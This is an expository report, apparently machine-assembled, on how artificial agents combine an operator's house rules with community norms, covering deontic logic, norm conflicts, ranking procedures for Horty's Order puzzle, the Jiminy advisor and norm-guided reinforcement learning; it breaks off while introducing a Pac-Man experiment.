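# Prioritized norm systems: how artificial agents combine an operator's rules with social norms

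## House rules, social norms and the ways to give them strength

A prioritized norm system is a set of norms together with a method for deciding which to follow when an agent cannot comply with them all. A norm is a statement that something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often only under a condition. Researchers in logic, artificial intelligence and robotics design such systems for robots and software agents that work among people. Such an agent answers to its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. It also has to get along with the people who live, work or wait where it operates, who have their own expectations about how anyone should behave.

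The vocabulary comes from deontic logic, the study of what follows from statements about duty and permission. The most common approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), takes obligation as the basic notion and defines the others from it. If O p means "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ means "not", then p is forbidden when O ¬p holds and permitted when O ¬p does not hold. "Do not enter" and "you must stay outside" therefore express the same norm. An agent can violate a norm such as "staff only", unlike a physical limit such as a wall, so O p does not entail p.

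### House rules and community norms

A house rule is a norm that the operator sets for the agent or the place, such as no filming in the lobby or no entry to the pharmacy. A community norm is an expectation that the people in a setting share, usually without having written it down. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, drew a comparable distinction for human institutions by sorting institutional statements into rules, norms and shared strategies. A rule differs from a norm chiefly by its "or else", a sanction for non-compliance. (Their "norm" is narrower than the usage in robotics, where the word covers both.) A later paper, *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), objects that some "or else" lies behind every such statement apart from mere routine, which makes the distinction less clear.

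The objection seems right, since a robot that rattles down a corridor at night will draw complaints even if no rule forbids rattling. But house rules and community norms still differ in practice. The operator wrote the house rules and so knows all of them, and can load them into the robot, check its logs for breaches and take it out of service. Nobody has a full list of community norms, which people enforce with a remark or a look and make exceptions to without announcing them.

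*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given community and context. The norm exists only if enough members of the community demand that others comply and in fact comply themselves. The strength of the demand ranges from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription.

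To find out how far norms depend on context, the researchers showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Some participants typed what one is supposed to do there, and others typed what one is not allowed to do. For each of eight scenes, the researchers took the ten most frequently mentioned prescriptions and the ten most frequently mentioned prohibitions. Seventy of the 80 prescriptions appeared on the list for only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. The scenes were very different from each other, so these figures probably overstate how much norms would differ between, say, two wards of one hospital. Still, an engineer could not write one short list of norms that suits every setting.

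Engineers can still write community norms down. In *Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots*, Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues gave a mobile robot a list of pairs, each consisting of a condition and an action that becomes mandatory when the condition holds. For example, the robot must greet a person it meets, stop and ask to pass when someone close by is blocking its way, and say thanks after receiving help. Many earlier systems mixed such norms into the description of the robot's task, which made them hard to change. With a separate list, a designer can switch individual norms on or off, but cannot make one active norm stronger than another. When several pairs apply before the same step, the robot performs all the actions in the order of the list. This works for greeting and explaining, but it doesn't resolve conflicts in which one norm demands what another forbids.

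### A conflict in a care home

This report applies every method to the same invented example. A robot patrols the corridors of a care home during rest hours. A resident behind one of the doors calls out without words, so nobody has invited the robot in. House rule H forbids the robot to enter a resident's room uninvited. Community norm D requires a response to anyone in distress, and community norm Q requires everyone to keep quiet during rest hours. The robot has no silent alarm, so it has three options: enter the room, call staff aloud from the door, or move on. Entering violates H, calling violates Q, and moving on violates D. This is a norm conflict, a situation in which no available action satisfies every norm that applies.

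Goble (2009) remarks in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* that such conflicts look commonplace, yet standard deontic logic, the most studied system in the field, rules them out. One of its axioms is that p and ¬p are never both obligatory. Let r stand for "the robot responds", which in the care home it can do only by entering or by calling. Norm D makes r obligatory, written O r. Rule H makes not entering obligatory and norm Q makes not calling obligatory, so together they give O ¬r. By the axiom, the description of the care home is a contradiction.

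Deleting the axiom does not help. The remaining principles still permit this derivation, for any statement q whatever:

1. O r and O ¬r. This is the conflict.
2. O (r and ¬r), because the logic merges two obligations into an obligation to do both.
3. "r and ¬r" entails q, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything.
4. O q, because whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory.

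If q stands for "the robot floods the kitchen", the robot has a duty to flood the kitchen. It also has a duty not to flood it. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

One can block the derivation at any step after the first by refusing to merge obligations, refusing to pass them on to their consequences, or adopting a logic in which contradictions do not entail everything. Each of these repairs also blocks some harmless inferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. Separately, this person ought to visit Tom and, if visiting Tom, to hand over a letter. Under all three repairs, one can no longer conclude that the person ought to hand over the letter, though Jones has nothing to do with it. Newer "adaptive" logics suspend a principle only for the obligations in conflict, so they keep most of the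 other inferences. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) takes a blunter approach. Its logic allows only obligations with a single content, not obligations to do "p and q" or "p or q", and an action can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, ask for one mechanism that keeps a conflict from spreading through the rest of the agent's reasoning and a separate one that settles what to do. The second is needed because a logic that allows both O r and O ¬r still doesn't determine what the robot at the door should do.

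### Four ways to give a norm strength

To get the robot moving, a designer has to make some norms count for more than others. Four devices do this, often in combination.

A hard constraint rules out an option regardless of its other merits. For example, a lift does not move with its doors open, even if its passengers are late.

When two norms conflict, one can override the other while both remain in the system. For example, the duty to rush a choking child to hospital overrides the duty to keep a lunch appointment. A rule is defeasible if its conclusion holds unless another rule or fact overrides it. The superiority relation is the set of pairs that records which rule overrides which.

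A strict order, also called a lexicographic order, ranks the norms from top to bottom, and a lower norm matters only when options tie on every higher one. A delivery robot that ranks safety above punctuality compares arrival times only among routes that are equally safe.

A weight is a number that measures how serious one unit of violation is. The agent adds up the weighted violations for each option and chooses the option with the lowest total. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, a self-driving car ought to move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) and ought not to move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). When a cyclist is there, the car stays put, because staying put gives a total of 1 and moving right gives 2. If the car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist, their method uses the worst case, and the car again stays put. A norm with a weight is a soft norm, which means that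 violating it counts against an option without ruling it out.

Hard constraints leave the agent with no permitted action when every option violates one. Overriding rules require the designer to judge each pair of norms, and any pair the designer forgets stays unresolved. A strict order leaves no such gaps, but it lets the smallest difference on a higher norm outweigh any difference on the norms below it. With weights, many small violations can add up to more than one large one, which the designer may not want, and someone has to set the weights. Because each method has drawbacks, mixtures are common. Malle and colleagues would let a robot trade norms off by their force, but suggest a threshold at which it has to consult a supervisor first.

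An operator should decide deliberately whether to make all house rules hard constraints and all community norms weights, rather than let this happen as a side effect of the file format. Under that arrangement, the care home robot would never enter a room uninvited, whatever it heard through the door. An operator may want that.

### Three maxims from the law

Designers of software agents commonly borrow three maxims from law to resolve conflicts between norms. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* gives their full Latin forms. Under *lex superior derogat legi inferiori*, the norm from the higher authority prevails, so a statute overrides a by-law. Under *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, the more specific norm prevails, so a rule about ambulances overrides a rule about vehicles. Under *lex posterior derogat legi priori*, the later norm prevails, so this year's rule overrides last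 year's.

A more specific norm can take priority over a general one. Malle and colleagues imagine a hospital robot that starts with a norm to be quiet in a patient's room and later learns to answer if a patient there asks a question. The second norm applies in a narrower set of situations, where it takes priority over the first. Engesser and Ciabattoni get the same effect by giving the more specific norm a higher numerical weight.

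The other two maxims, which rank norms by authority and by date, fit community norms badly. Nobody issued the expectation that one responds to a cry, so it has no place in a hierarchy of authorities and no date. An operator who wants to rank by authority must first decide where the community belongs in that hierarchy, and that decision largely determines the ranking. Specificity does work for unwritten norms, but only where one norm's conditions fall inside the other's. Uninvited entry and distress only overlap, so specificity can't rank the norms that govern them. The maxims can also give conflicting results, as when an old specific rule conflicts with a new general one.

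### Duties that arise from a violation

The agent violates whichever norm loses, and that violation may bring further norms into force. An obligation that arises from violating another obligation is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise; if the library books are late, you must pay a fine. A care home might well attach one to rule H, so that a robot that has entered uninvited must leave as soon as a nurse arrives.

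These obligations also break standard deontic logic. Roderick Chisholm raised the problem in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with four sentences. You ought to keep your promise to help a friend on Friday. It ought to be that, if you keep it, you do not apologise on Saturday. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise. You do not keep it. All four can be true together, yet in the logic the first two imply an obligation not to apologise and the last two imply an obligation to apologise, which the axiom against conflicts rules out. Even without that axiom, one can derive that you ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

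Much of the dispute is about when one may detach an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. Some logicians do so when the condition is true, so if you broke the promise, you ought to apologise. Others do so only when the condition is itself obligatory. On their view, since you ought to keep the promise, you ought not to apologise, whatever you in fact do. Accepting both approaches without restriction brings the contradiction back. The first approach suits a robot better, because a robot has to act in the situation it is actually in. But given the norm "if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently", that approach gives Doe a duty to kill her gently merely because he is going to kill her, even though he could still avoid it.

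Weights make the simple cases easy, as Engesser and Ciabattoni point out. Suppose keeping a promise has weight a and apologising for breaking it has weight b, both positive. An agent that breaks the promise and apologises incurs a penalty of a, while one that breaks it and says nothing incurs a + b. Apologising is therefore better whatever the two weights are. Their values matter only when other norms bear on the same choice.

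### Planning when actions can go wrong

All this assumes that each action has one predictable result, but a real robot may set off down a corridor and find a trolley in the way. The usual model for such situations is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each new state. From the end of the corridor, "go to room 12" might bring the robot to the door nine times in ten and leave it stuck behind the trolley once in ten. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, including when the robot is stuck. The model usually also contains rewards, and the best policy is the one that collects the most. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the rewards out and instead penalize the agent for suspending norms.

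Since such a process can run forever, costs can add up without limit. A discount factor, a number below 1, prevents this by multiplying a cost once for every step into the future. With a factor of 0.9, a violation with a cost of 10 counts as 9 if it happens one step from now and 8.1 if it happens two steps from now. If it happens at every step forever, the total is 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. Choosing the factor involves a moral judgment, because a low factor gives almost no weight to violations in the distant future.

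Malle and colleagues raise two objections to the plain model. First, its rewards depend on the states that actions bring about. A robot that delivers bad news bluntly therefore earns the same reward as one that delivers it politely, since both reach the state "news delivered". A designer could add the listener's feelings to the state, but would then have to model them. Second, only the current state of a Markov process matters for what comes next, whereas norms often depend on the past. For example, whether a robot may enter a room depends on whether someone invited it a minute ago. Writing the whole past into the state would create more states than a computer can handle. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead run a small automaton for each norm alongside the model. Each automaton tracks only as much of the history as its norm needs.

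## Ranking norms by who issued them: three officers and a smart home

Armies and developers of language models both rank instructions by their source, so that the higher authority prevails. But a ranking of issuers doesn't always settle what an agent should do, even when nobody disputes the ranks and every norm is clear. The standard example is the philosopher John Horty's Order puzzle. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) uses it to compare three ways of applying ranked norms.

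Corporal O'Reilly takes orders from three officers. A Captain, who hates the cold, orders the heating on in winter. A Major, who wants to save energy, orders the window kept shut in winter. A Colonel, who dislikes being too warm and does not care about energy, orders the window open whenever the heating is on. It is winter, the heating is off, and O'Reilly has to decide what to do about the heating and the window.

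The Colonel outranks the other two officers, but the Colonel's order applies only if a condition is met, and only the Captain, the lowest-ranking of the three, wants it met.

### Three procedures for one ranking

Liao and colleagues describe such cases with a hierarchical abstract normative system, which has four parts:

- L, a stock of simple statements and their negations.
- N, a set of norms, each a pair (a, x) that means "if a, then x is obligatory".
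- C, the context, a consistent set of facts.
- r, a function that gives each norm a number, with higher numbers for stronger norms.

The system is "abstract" because it has no "and" or "or", only negation. Here w stands for winter, h for heating on and o for window open. The Captain's order is (w, h) with rank 1, the Major's is (w, ¬o) with rank 2, and the Colonel's is (h, o) with rank 3. The context contains the fact w. If one draws each norm as an arrow, an obligation follows when a path of arrows leads to it from a fact. The path from w through h to o conflicts with the path from w to ¬o.

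The procedure that Liao and colleagues call Greedy starts from the facts. At each step, it finds the norms whose condition is a fact or an obligation already derived, excludes any that would contradict those facts or obligations, and applies the highest-ranked norm that remains.

1. At the start only winter is a fact, so only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply. The Major ranks higher, so the window must stay shut.
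2. The Captain's order is now the only one left whose condition holds, so the heating must be on.
3. The heating triggers the Colonel's order, but an open window would contradict step 1, so this order drops out.

Greedy therefore gives heating on and window shut. The Colonel's order loses because it comes into play too late.

Reduction starts from a guess at the final set of obligations. Every norm whose condition is a fact or part of the guess becomes unconditional and keeps its rank. Greedy is run on these unconditional norms, and the guess is accepted only if Greedy returns the same set. Suppose the guess is heating on and window open. All three conditions hold, so the orders become "window open" (rank 3), "window shut" (rank 2) and "heating on" (rank 1). Greedy adds "window open", skips "window shut" and adds "heating on", which matches the guess. The guess "heating on, window shut" triggers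 the same three orders, so Greedy again returns heating on and window open, which doesn't match that guess. Every other guess also fails, so Reduction gives heating on and window open.

Optimization goes through the norms from the top rank down and keeps each one that is consistent with those it has already kept. It keeps the Colonel's order, which requires nothing while the heating is off, and then the Major's order to keep the window shut. It rejects the Captain's order to turn the heating on, because that would trigger the Colonel's order to open the window, which conflicts with the Major's. The only resulting obligation is to keep the window shut.

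| Procedure | Obligations | Whose order O'Reilly breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | heating on, window shut | the Colonel's |
| Reduction | heating on, window open | the Major's |
| Optimization | window shut | the Captain's, if the heating stays off |

Given the same ranks and facts, each procedure disobeys a different officer. If a ranking is meant to protect higher orders at the expense of lower ones, Greedy does worst and Optimization does best, although the Captain stays cold under Optimization.

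Optimization has a gap, though, because its output does not include an obligation to leave the heating off. O'Reilly could turn the heating on, keep the window shut, meet every obligation in the output and still break the Colonel's order. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that one might read the order as also meaning "if the window is shut, keep the heating off", but they apply only explicitly given norms.

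Preference-based systems would close this gap. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, distinguishes these systems, which rank possible situations from better to worse, from norm-based systems, which compute obligations from an explicit set of norms. Ranking O'Reilly's four possible situations by the most senior order each one breaks puts "heating off, window shut" first, because it breaks only the Captain's order. That ranking covers the heating as well as the window. According to Parent, norm-based systems handle exceptions better, preference-based systems handle contrary-to-duty obligations better, and combining their strengths remains difficult.

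### When the answer is not unique or does not last

When no two norms share a rank, Greedy and Optimization return exactly one answer, but Reduction may return two. Liao and colleagues give an example that uses letters for the norms' terms, which a hotel robot can illustrate. The weakest norm requires the robot to be in the lobby when it is on duty, and a stronger one requires it to stay out of the lobby when it is on duty. A still stronger norm requires it to greet guests if it is in the lobby, and the strongest requires it to be in the lobby if it greets guests. If the guess is "in the lobby, greeting guests", the norms lead back to that guess, because the strongest norm now supports being in the lobby. If the guess is "out of the lobby", the norms also lead back to it, because the two norms about greeting do not apply.

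Reduction can also return nothing. Suppose the Captain orders the heating on, the Major orders the window open whenever the heating is on, and the Colonel orders the heating off whenever the window is open. Every guessed set then leads to a different one. A robot using Reduction would need a fallback for such cases.

Greedy has a different weakness, which is that its advice can reverse while an agent is following it. Once the heating is on, all three procedures give the result that the window should be open, because the Colonel's order no longer depends on the Captain's. If O'Reilly follows Greedy's advice by turning the heating on first, then runs the procedure again before touching the window, the advice changes from keeping the window closed to opening it. A robot that reviews its norms after every action would repeatedly face such reversals.

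### Weakest link and last link

Liao and colleagues explain the difference between Greedy and Reduction with abstract argumentation, a theory Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The theory considers only which arguments attack which, not what the arguments contain. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in a larger admissible set. The grounded extension is a more cautious choice. To build it, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds the arguments they defend, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to add.

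In the Order puzzle, each path from a fact is an argument. "It is winter, so the heating must be on, so the window must be open" uses the Captain's and the Colonel's orders. "It is winter, so the window must be shut" uses the Major's. These arguments attack each other, and to decide between them, one has to derive each argument's strength from the ranks of its norms.

The weakest-link principle makes an argument as strong as its weakest norm. The argument for opening the window has strength 1 and the argument for shutting it has strength 2, so the window stays shut, as in Greedy. The last-link principle makes an argument as strong as its final norm, so the strengths become 3 and 2 and the window opens, as in Reduction. Liao and colleagues prove that these matches hold for every system in which no two norms share a rank. Their version of the weakest-link principle ignores norms that both arguments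 use, because two arguments that start from the same weak norm could otherwise tie, however much their other norms differed.

Neither principle reproduces Optimization's result. The argument "it is winter, so the heating must be on" conflicts with no other argument, so no measure of strength can remove it. To get that result, Liao and colleagues have to add defeats against every argument that uses a norm Optimization has discarded.

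The choice between the two principles depends on where an order gets its authority. Under the last-link principle, the Colonel's order has a colonel's authority however its condition came about, while under the weakest-link principle it has no more authority than whatever brought it into force. The weakest link suits reasoning about evidence, since a conclusion is no more certain than its least certain premise. For orders, the last link seems closer to ordinary practice, because O'Reilly could hardly dismiss the Colonel's order on the grounds that only a Captain wanted the heating on.

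### The puzzle with an operator and a community

The same structure can easily arise in a care home. Suppose the operator ranks above the community of residents and their families. The community has a mild custom that the robot brings residents tea during rest hours, and a stronger custom that it keeps quiet during those hours. The operator's house rule requires the robot to sound a warning tone whenever it carries hot liquid.

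Under Greedy, the robot carries the tea in silence. Under Reduction, it carries the tea, sounds the tone and wakes people up. Under Optimization, it has to keep quiet and has no duty to bring tea. An operator who specified that house rules outrank community norms could still get a robot that carries scalding tea without sounding the tone, as happens under Greedy, because the house rule has the highest rank but applies only because of the weakest custom.

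The officer example also makes ranking look easier than it is, because each officer issues only one order, while operators and communities each have many norms. Ranking the operator above the community does not determine whether the norm about tea or the one about quiet matters more, since both come from the community. All three procedures, as defined above, require every norm to have a rank, with no ties, so a designer would also have to rank the norms within each group. Defeasible deontic logic uses a superiority relation, which does not require a full ranking.

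### A smart home and a teenager

Unlike officers, the parties affected by a household device do not share a chain of command. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) propose a component that represents each party by a set of norms and compares the arguments that follow from them. They named it after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience.

In their example, a smart home monitors its air and detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Possession is illegal there. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the law. Each norm carries labels for the values it serves, and the norms and observations produce five arguments:

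- A, from the parents: do not alert the police. Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour (health), parents should be alerted to bad behaviour (responsibility), and once they have been, the police should not be (autonomy).
- B, from the law: alert the police. A minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally (health and legality), and illegal behaviour calls for the police (legality).
- C, from the manufacturer: do not alert the police. The company should do good to its consumers (good to consumers), and so should not report them unless the law requires it (privacy).
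- D, from the child: if the marijuana is for medical use, it does not follow that smoking it is illegal.
- E, from the home's own observations: the smoking is recreational.

B conflicts with A and with C. D attacks B differently, accepting that the child is smoking but denying that illegality follows from it. E removes the assumption D depends on, and nothing attacks E, so D is defeated. The two preferred extensions are {B, E}, on which the home alerts the police, and {A, C, E}, on which it does not.

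To choose between them, Liao and colleagues assume an order of values: legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and, last, health. The extension {B, E} serves legality and health. The extension {A, C, E} serves responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. An order of single values does not yet say which of these two sets is better, so the paper considers two ways of comparing sets:

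- Under the elitist principle, set V is at least as good as set W if W contains some value that every value in V equals or exceeds.
- Under the democratic principle, V is at least as good as W if, for every value in W, V contains one that equals or exceeds it.

When the values form a single chain, as they do here, the elitist principle amounts to comparing the lowest value in each set, and the democratic principle to comparing the highest. Health is the lowest value in both sets, so the elitist principle leaves them tied. The democratic principle selects {B, E} because its highest value, legality, outranks responsibility, the highest value in the other set. The home therefore calls the police.

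The elitist result depends heavily on how the designer labels the norms. Without the health label on the parents' norm, the lowest value on their side would be "good to consumers", which ranks above health, and the elitist principle would keep the police out. If the law's norm lacked the label, the same principle would bring them in. It seems wrong for the outcome to depend on whether a rule about marijuana "serves health".

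The democratic principle has the opposite fault, because only the top value matters. Four values are served only by the no-police side, but the result would be the same if there were forty. Liao and colleagues say they do not want a system that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image. But if legality is ranked first, the democratic principle makes the law's side win whenever it is the only side that serves legality.

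The home is also meant to explain its decisions, and argumentation lets it do so. It can report that B is accepted because B defeats its attackers A and C, and E defeats D. But part of this explanation is circular, since A and C attack B just as B attacks them. The value order breaks the circle, so an explanation to a parent who asked why the police were at the door would need to include it.

### Ranking the stakeholders last

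In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) drop the fixed order and build in no general ranking of stakeholders, purposes or values, because people may not agree on one. They also doubt that a device that reported every offence would sell: "who would then want to buy such a totalitarian 'surveillance' device?"

Their advisor first works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately. If the recommendations clash, it has three further steps, and it can stop as soon as one of them removes the clash:

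1. It pools the arguments, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
2. It merges the norms, so that a new argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
3. It ranks the stakeholders, using special norms that say who takes precedence in which circumstances.

In the worked example, a smart speaker that collects recordings has picked up signs of a grave danger to society. Legal norms require the device to comply with the law and companies doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The household's norms are to protect users' privacy and to report grave dangers. The manufacturer's norm is to collect data without permission when a danger appears.

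Taken separately, the three sets of norms recommend complying with the law, protecting privacy and collecting data without permission, and these recommendations conflict. Pooling the arguments leaves two packages: collect the data and report the danger, or protect privacy. Merging the norms is worse because it leaves three packages. The manufacturer's norms count being on the Norwegian company register as doing business in Norway, and combining this with the law's norm produces a new argument for complying with the GDPR.

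Merging the norms can also make ranking them unnecessary. In a variant of the example, a legal permission not to protect privacy replaces the GDPR norm. The merged norms then support a single package, which is to comply with the law and report the danger.

In the original version, the conflict has to be resolved by ranking. The law takes precedence over the manufacturer when a device collects data. It also takes precedence over the household when there is a danger, but the household takes precedence over the law when there is none. The speaker ends up complying with the law, reporting the danger and complying with the GDPR. This combination is odd because the GDPR is itself a privacy law, yet the norm to protect privacy has been defeated. The duty to report comes from the household, so ranking the law above the household preserved one household norm by defeating another.

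When norms are ranked by circumstances, stakeholders may still disagree about what the circumstances are, such as whether a situation is life-threatening. Liao and colleagues include a safeguard to stop a stakeholder from gaining precedence merely through its own contested description of the situation. If the ranking still produces several answers or none, they suggest letting the agent choose as one option.

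This advisor would also treat O'Reilly's orders differently. It does not let one obligation trigger another, which avoids some of the paradoxes of deontic logic. A duty to turn the heating on would therefore not activate the Colonel's order, and the advisor would recommend heating on and window shut without detecting any conflict. The conflict would appear only once the heating was on, and the advisor might then need its ranking. This is a serious limitation for a robot, which should ideally notice that a task will trigger a house rule before it starts the task.

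### Joining the advisor to a learning agent

In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) connects a modified Jiminy to an agent that learns by trial and error. Alcaraz criticises the original Jiminy for requiring a lot of computation and for approving actions in advance without dealing with uncertainty about their effects. Another criticism is that stakeholders must reveal their reasoning, which a manufacturer with trade secrets may be unwilling to do.

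In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, a judging component checks the situation against each norm in turn after every action. Each stakeholder has an avatar, a model that supplies arguments about whether a norm applies in that situation. The thesis illustrates this with a self-driving taxi and the norm "do not stop on the road". The taxi company's avatar supplies the argument that the vehicle is an exception because it is a taxi. The law's avatar supplies the counterargument that the exception lapses when there is a parking space nearby. If the taxi has stopped beside an almost empty car park, no argument attacks this counterargument, so the exception is defeated, the norm applies and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

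The ranking of stakeholders matters only if the arguments leave a norm undecided, for example because two arguments attack each other. If one side has a stakeholder who outranks everyone on the other side, the system deletes the other side's attack. If the norm is still undecided, the system does not apply it. This default is lenient, and an operator might not want it for house rules.

During training, the agent learns to estimate two quantities for each action: the reward it can expect and the violations it can expect. It then applies a strict order, with violations ranked above reward. Alcaraz gives these figures for a taxi in a city with a 50 km/h limit, a customer waiting nearby and a parking space close at hand:

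| Action | Expected reward | Violation value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

Stopping and speeding each break a norm, so they drop out, and the taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

In this basic version all norms count equally, so if every available action broke exactly one norm, the agent would choose among the actions by fare. Alcaraz notes that a designer can instead track each norm separately and rank or weight the norms.

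The thesis also offers a variant with a tolerance margin, which softens the strict order. Suppose action a has a violation value of 0 and a reward of 10, action b has −1 and 20, and action c has −0.2 and 15. Under the strict order, the agent selects a. With a margin of 0.3, both a and c are acceptable on violations, and the agent selects c for its higher reward. The margin also helps when two estimates differ only because training has not quite finished, but someone has to choose its size.

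Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a grid of 100 squares, with three norms and two avatars. Over two million training steps, the agent soon learned to avoid violations and came close to the best reward possible without violating a norm. The trained agent no longer needs the avatars, so the stakeholders' reasoning can stay private. If the taxi causes an accident, investigators can reconnect the avatars to see which norms applied. The experiment shows that the system's parts work together, though a real street has far more than three norms.

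### Who supplies the order

One objection to the smart home example is that someone still has to rank legality above responsibility, and that ranking largely determines whether the home calls the police. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre anticipate this objection, and expect certification authorities to supply the relevant values and priorities when they approve a system for sale. If a system is not critical, the user can be free to set the order. They contrast a smart home with an aircraft's autopilot, which could kill hundreds of people if it malfunctioned.

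By that standard, the family could set the order in its own home. If it put responsibility above legality, the democratic principle would select {A, C, E} and the home would not alert the police. Legal norms would then have influence only as long as the family allowed it. A certification authority would probably keep legality at the top, and the home would report the teenager. The reply identifies who might set the order but gives no reason to prefer the family or the certification authority. The paper lists the choice of order as an open challenge. It suggests that another layer of argumentation may be needed to settle it, but that layer could also end in a tie.

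The later designs reduce the problem but do not remove it. *The Jiminy Advisor* assumes that the norms for ranking stakeholders are given, and says only that their source depends on the domain. Alcaraz likewise takes the order of stakeholders as an input. But both use a ranking only for disputes that the arguments do not settle, so a questionable ranking affects fewer decisions and has no effect in the case of the taxi beside the car park.

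Alcaraz also allows a person, called the operator in the thesis, to override all the avatars by switching a norm on or off by hand. The operator may understand a situation better than the avatars do, but an intruder could use the same switch, so Alcaraz suggests a protected set of norms that nobody can override in this way. Someone has to decide which norms belong in that set, and a taxi company and a police force would probably choose different ones.

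## Rules that override other rules: Pac-Man with ethical norms

If an agent ranks its operator above the community, the operator's rules take precedence in every conflict between them, including conflicts nobody foresaw. Defeasible deontic logic lets a designer decide which rule takes precedence for each conflicting pair, which suits norms that have exceptions. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) uses an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which one ought to return what one has borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. The norm still applies to everything else one has borrowed.

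### Three kinds of rule

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, use a version of the logic with three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule, a → b, has no exceptions. Whenever a holds, b follows.
- A defeasible rule, a ⇒ b, establishes b when a holds, unless something overrides it.
- A defeater, a ⇝ b, never establishes b. It can only stop a defeasible rule from establishing the opposite.

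Suppose the rule a ⇒ ¬c forbids c when a holds. The defeater b ⇝ c lifts this prohibition when b also holds, so that c is permitted but not required. To require c, the designer writes the defeasible rule b ⇒ c and ranks it above the first rule in the superiority relation. If the original prohibition were strict, c would stay forbidden despite either addition.

A permission that comes from a defeater is a strong permission. An act has weak permission if the agent cannot prove that the act is forbidden.

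The logic also needs rules that define when one thing counts as another. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic code that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A human driver sees at once that the second norm is an exception to the first, but a self-driving car also needs the rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It needs a definition of safety too, such as a rule that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

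### A small proof

A hospital delivery robot might have a house rule h, set by its operator, that requires it to keep moving in corridors so that it doesn't block them. A community norm c makes an exception: in a corridor, one stops for a person approaching with a walking frame.

- h: corridor ⇒ ¬stop
- c: corridor, walking frame ⇒ stop
- superiority relation: c > h

The robot is in a corridor and a patient with a walking frame is coming towards it. A proof that it ought to stop has three phases:

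1. Find a rule for stopping whose conditions all hold. Rule c qualifies.
2. Collect every rule against stopping. The only one is h.
3. Answer each of these rules, by showing either that its conditions fail or that a stronger applicable rule for stopping beats it. The conditions of h hold, but c beats h.

The robot therefore ought to stop. In an empty corridor, c does not apply, so nothing conflicts with h and the robot ought to keep moving.

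Now suppose the designer forgot to enter c > h. The proof that the robot ought to stop fails in the third phase because nothing beats h, and the proof that it ought to keep moving fails because nothing beats c. Unlike in standard deontic logic, the conflict does not spread to other norms, but neither obligation can be derived, so stopping and driving on are both weakly permitted. A robot whose goal is to deliver quickly will drive on, and the operator might learn of the missing pair only from a complaint.

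### Authority against specificity

The legal maxims conflict on this pair. Rule c has all the conditions of h and one more, so c > h under the maxim of specificity. The operator has more authority over the robot than the people in the corridor do, so h > c under the maxim of authority. The logic is guaranteed not to derive contradictory obligations only if the superiority relation has no loops. The designer therefore cannot enter both rankings, and someone has to choose between them.

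In the corridor, specificity seems the better guide, because whoever wrote "keep moving" was probably thinking of an ordinary corridor and would have accepted the exception if anyone had mentioned it. Specificity seems a worse guide when a house rule forbids entering an isolation ward and a patient inside beckons to the robot. The community norm of answering such a call may be more specific, but the operator presumably expected patients to beckon and wrote the rule anyway. The superiority relation can record both judgments, one for each pair of rules, whereas a general ranking of operator over community cannot.

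If the operator writes every house rule as a strict rule, those rules always apply, because the community's exceptions have no effect.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested the logic on an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. The maze is 20 by 11 cells and contains 97 food pellets and two wandering ghosts, one blue and one orange. The agent earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point with every step. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the agent loses 500 points and the game ends. But if Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

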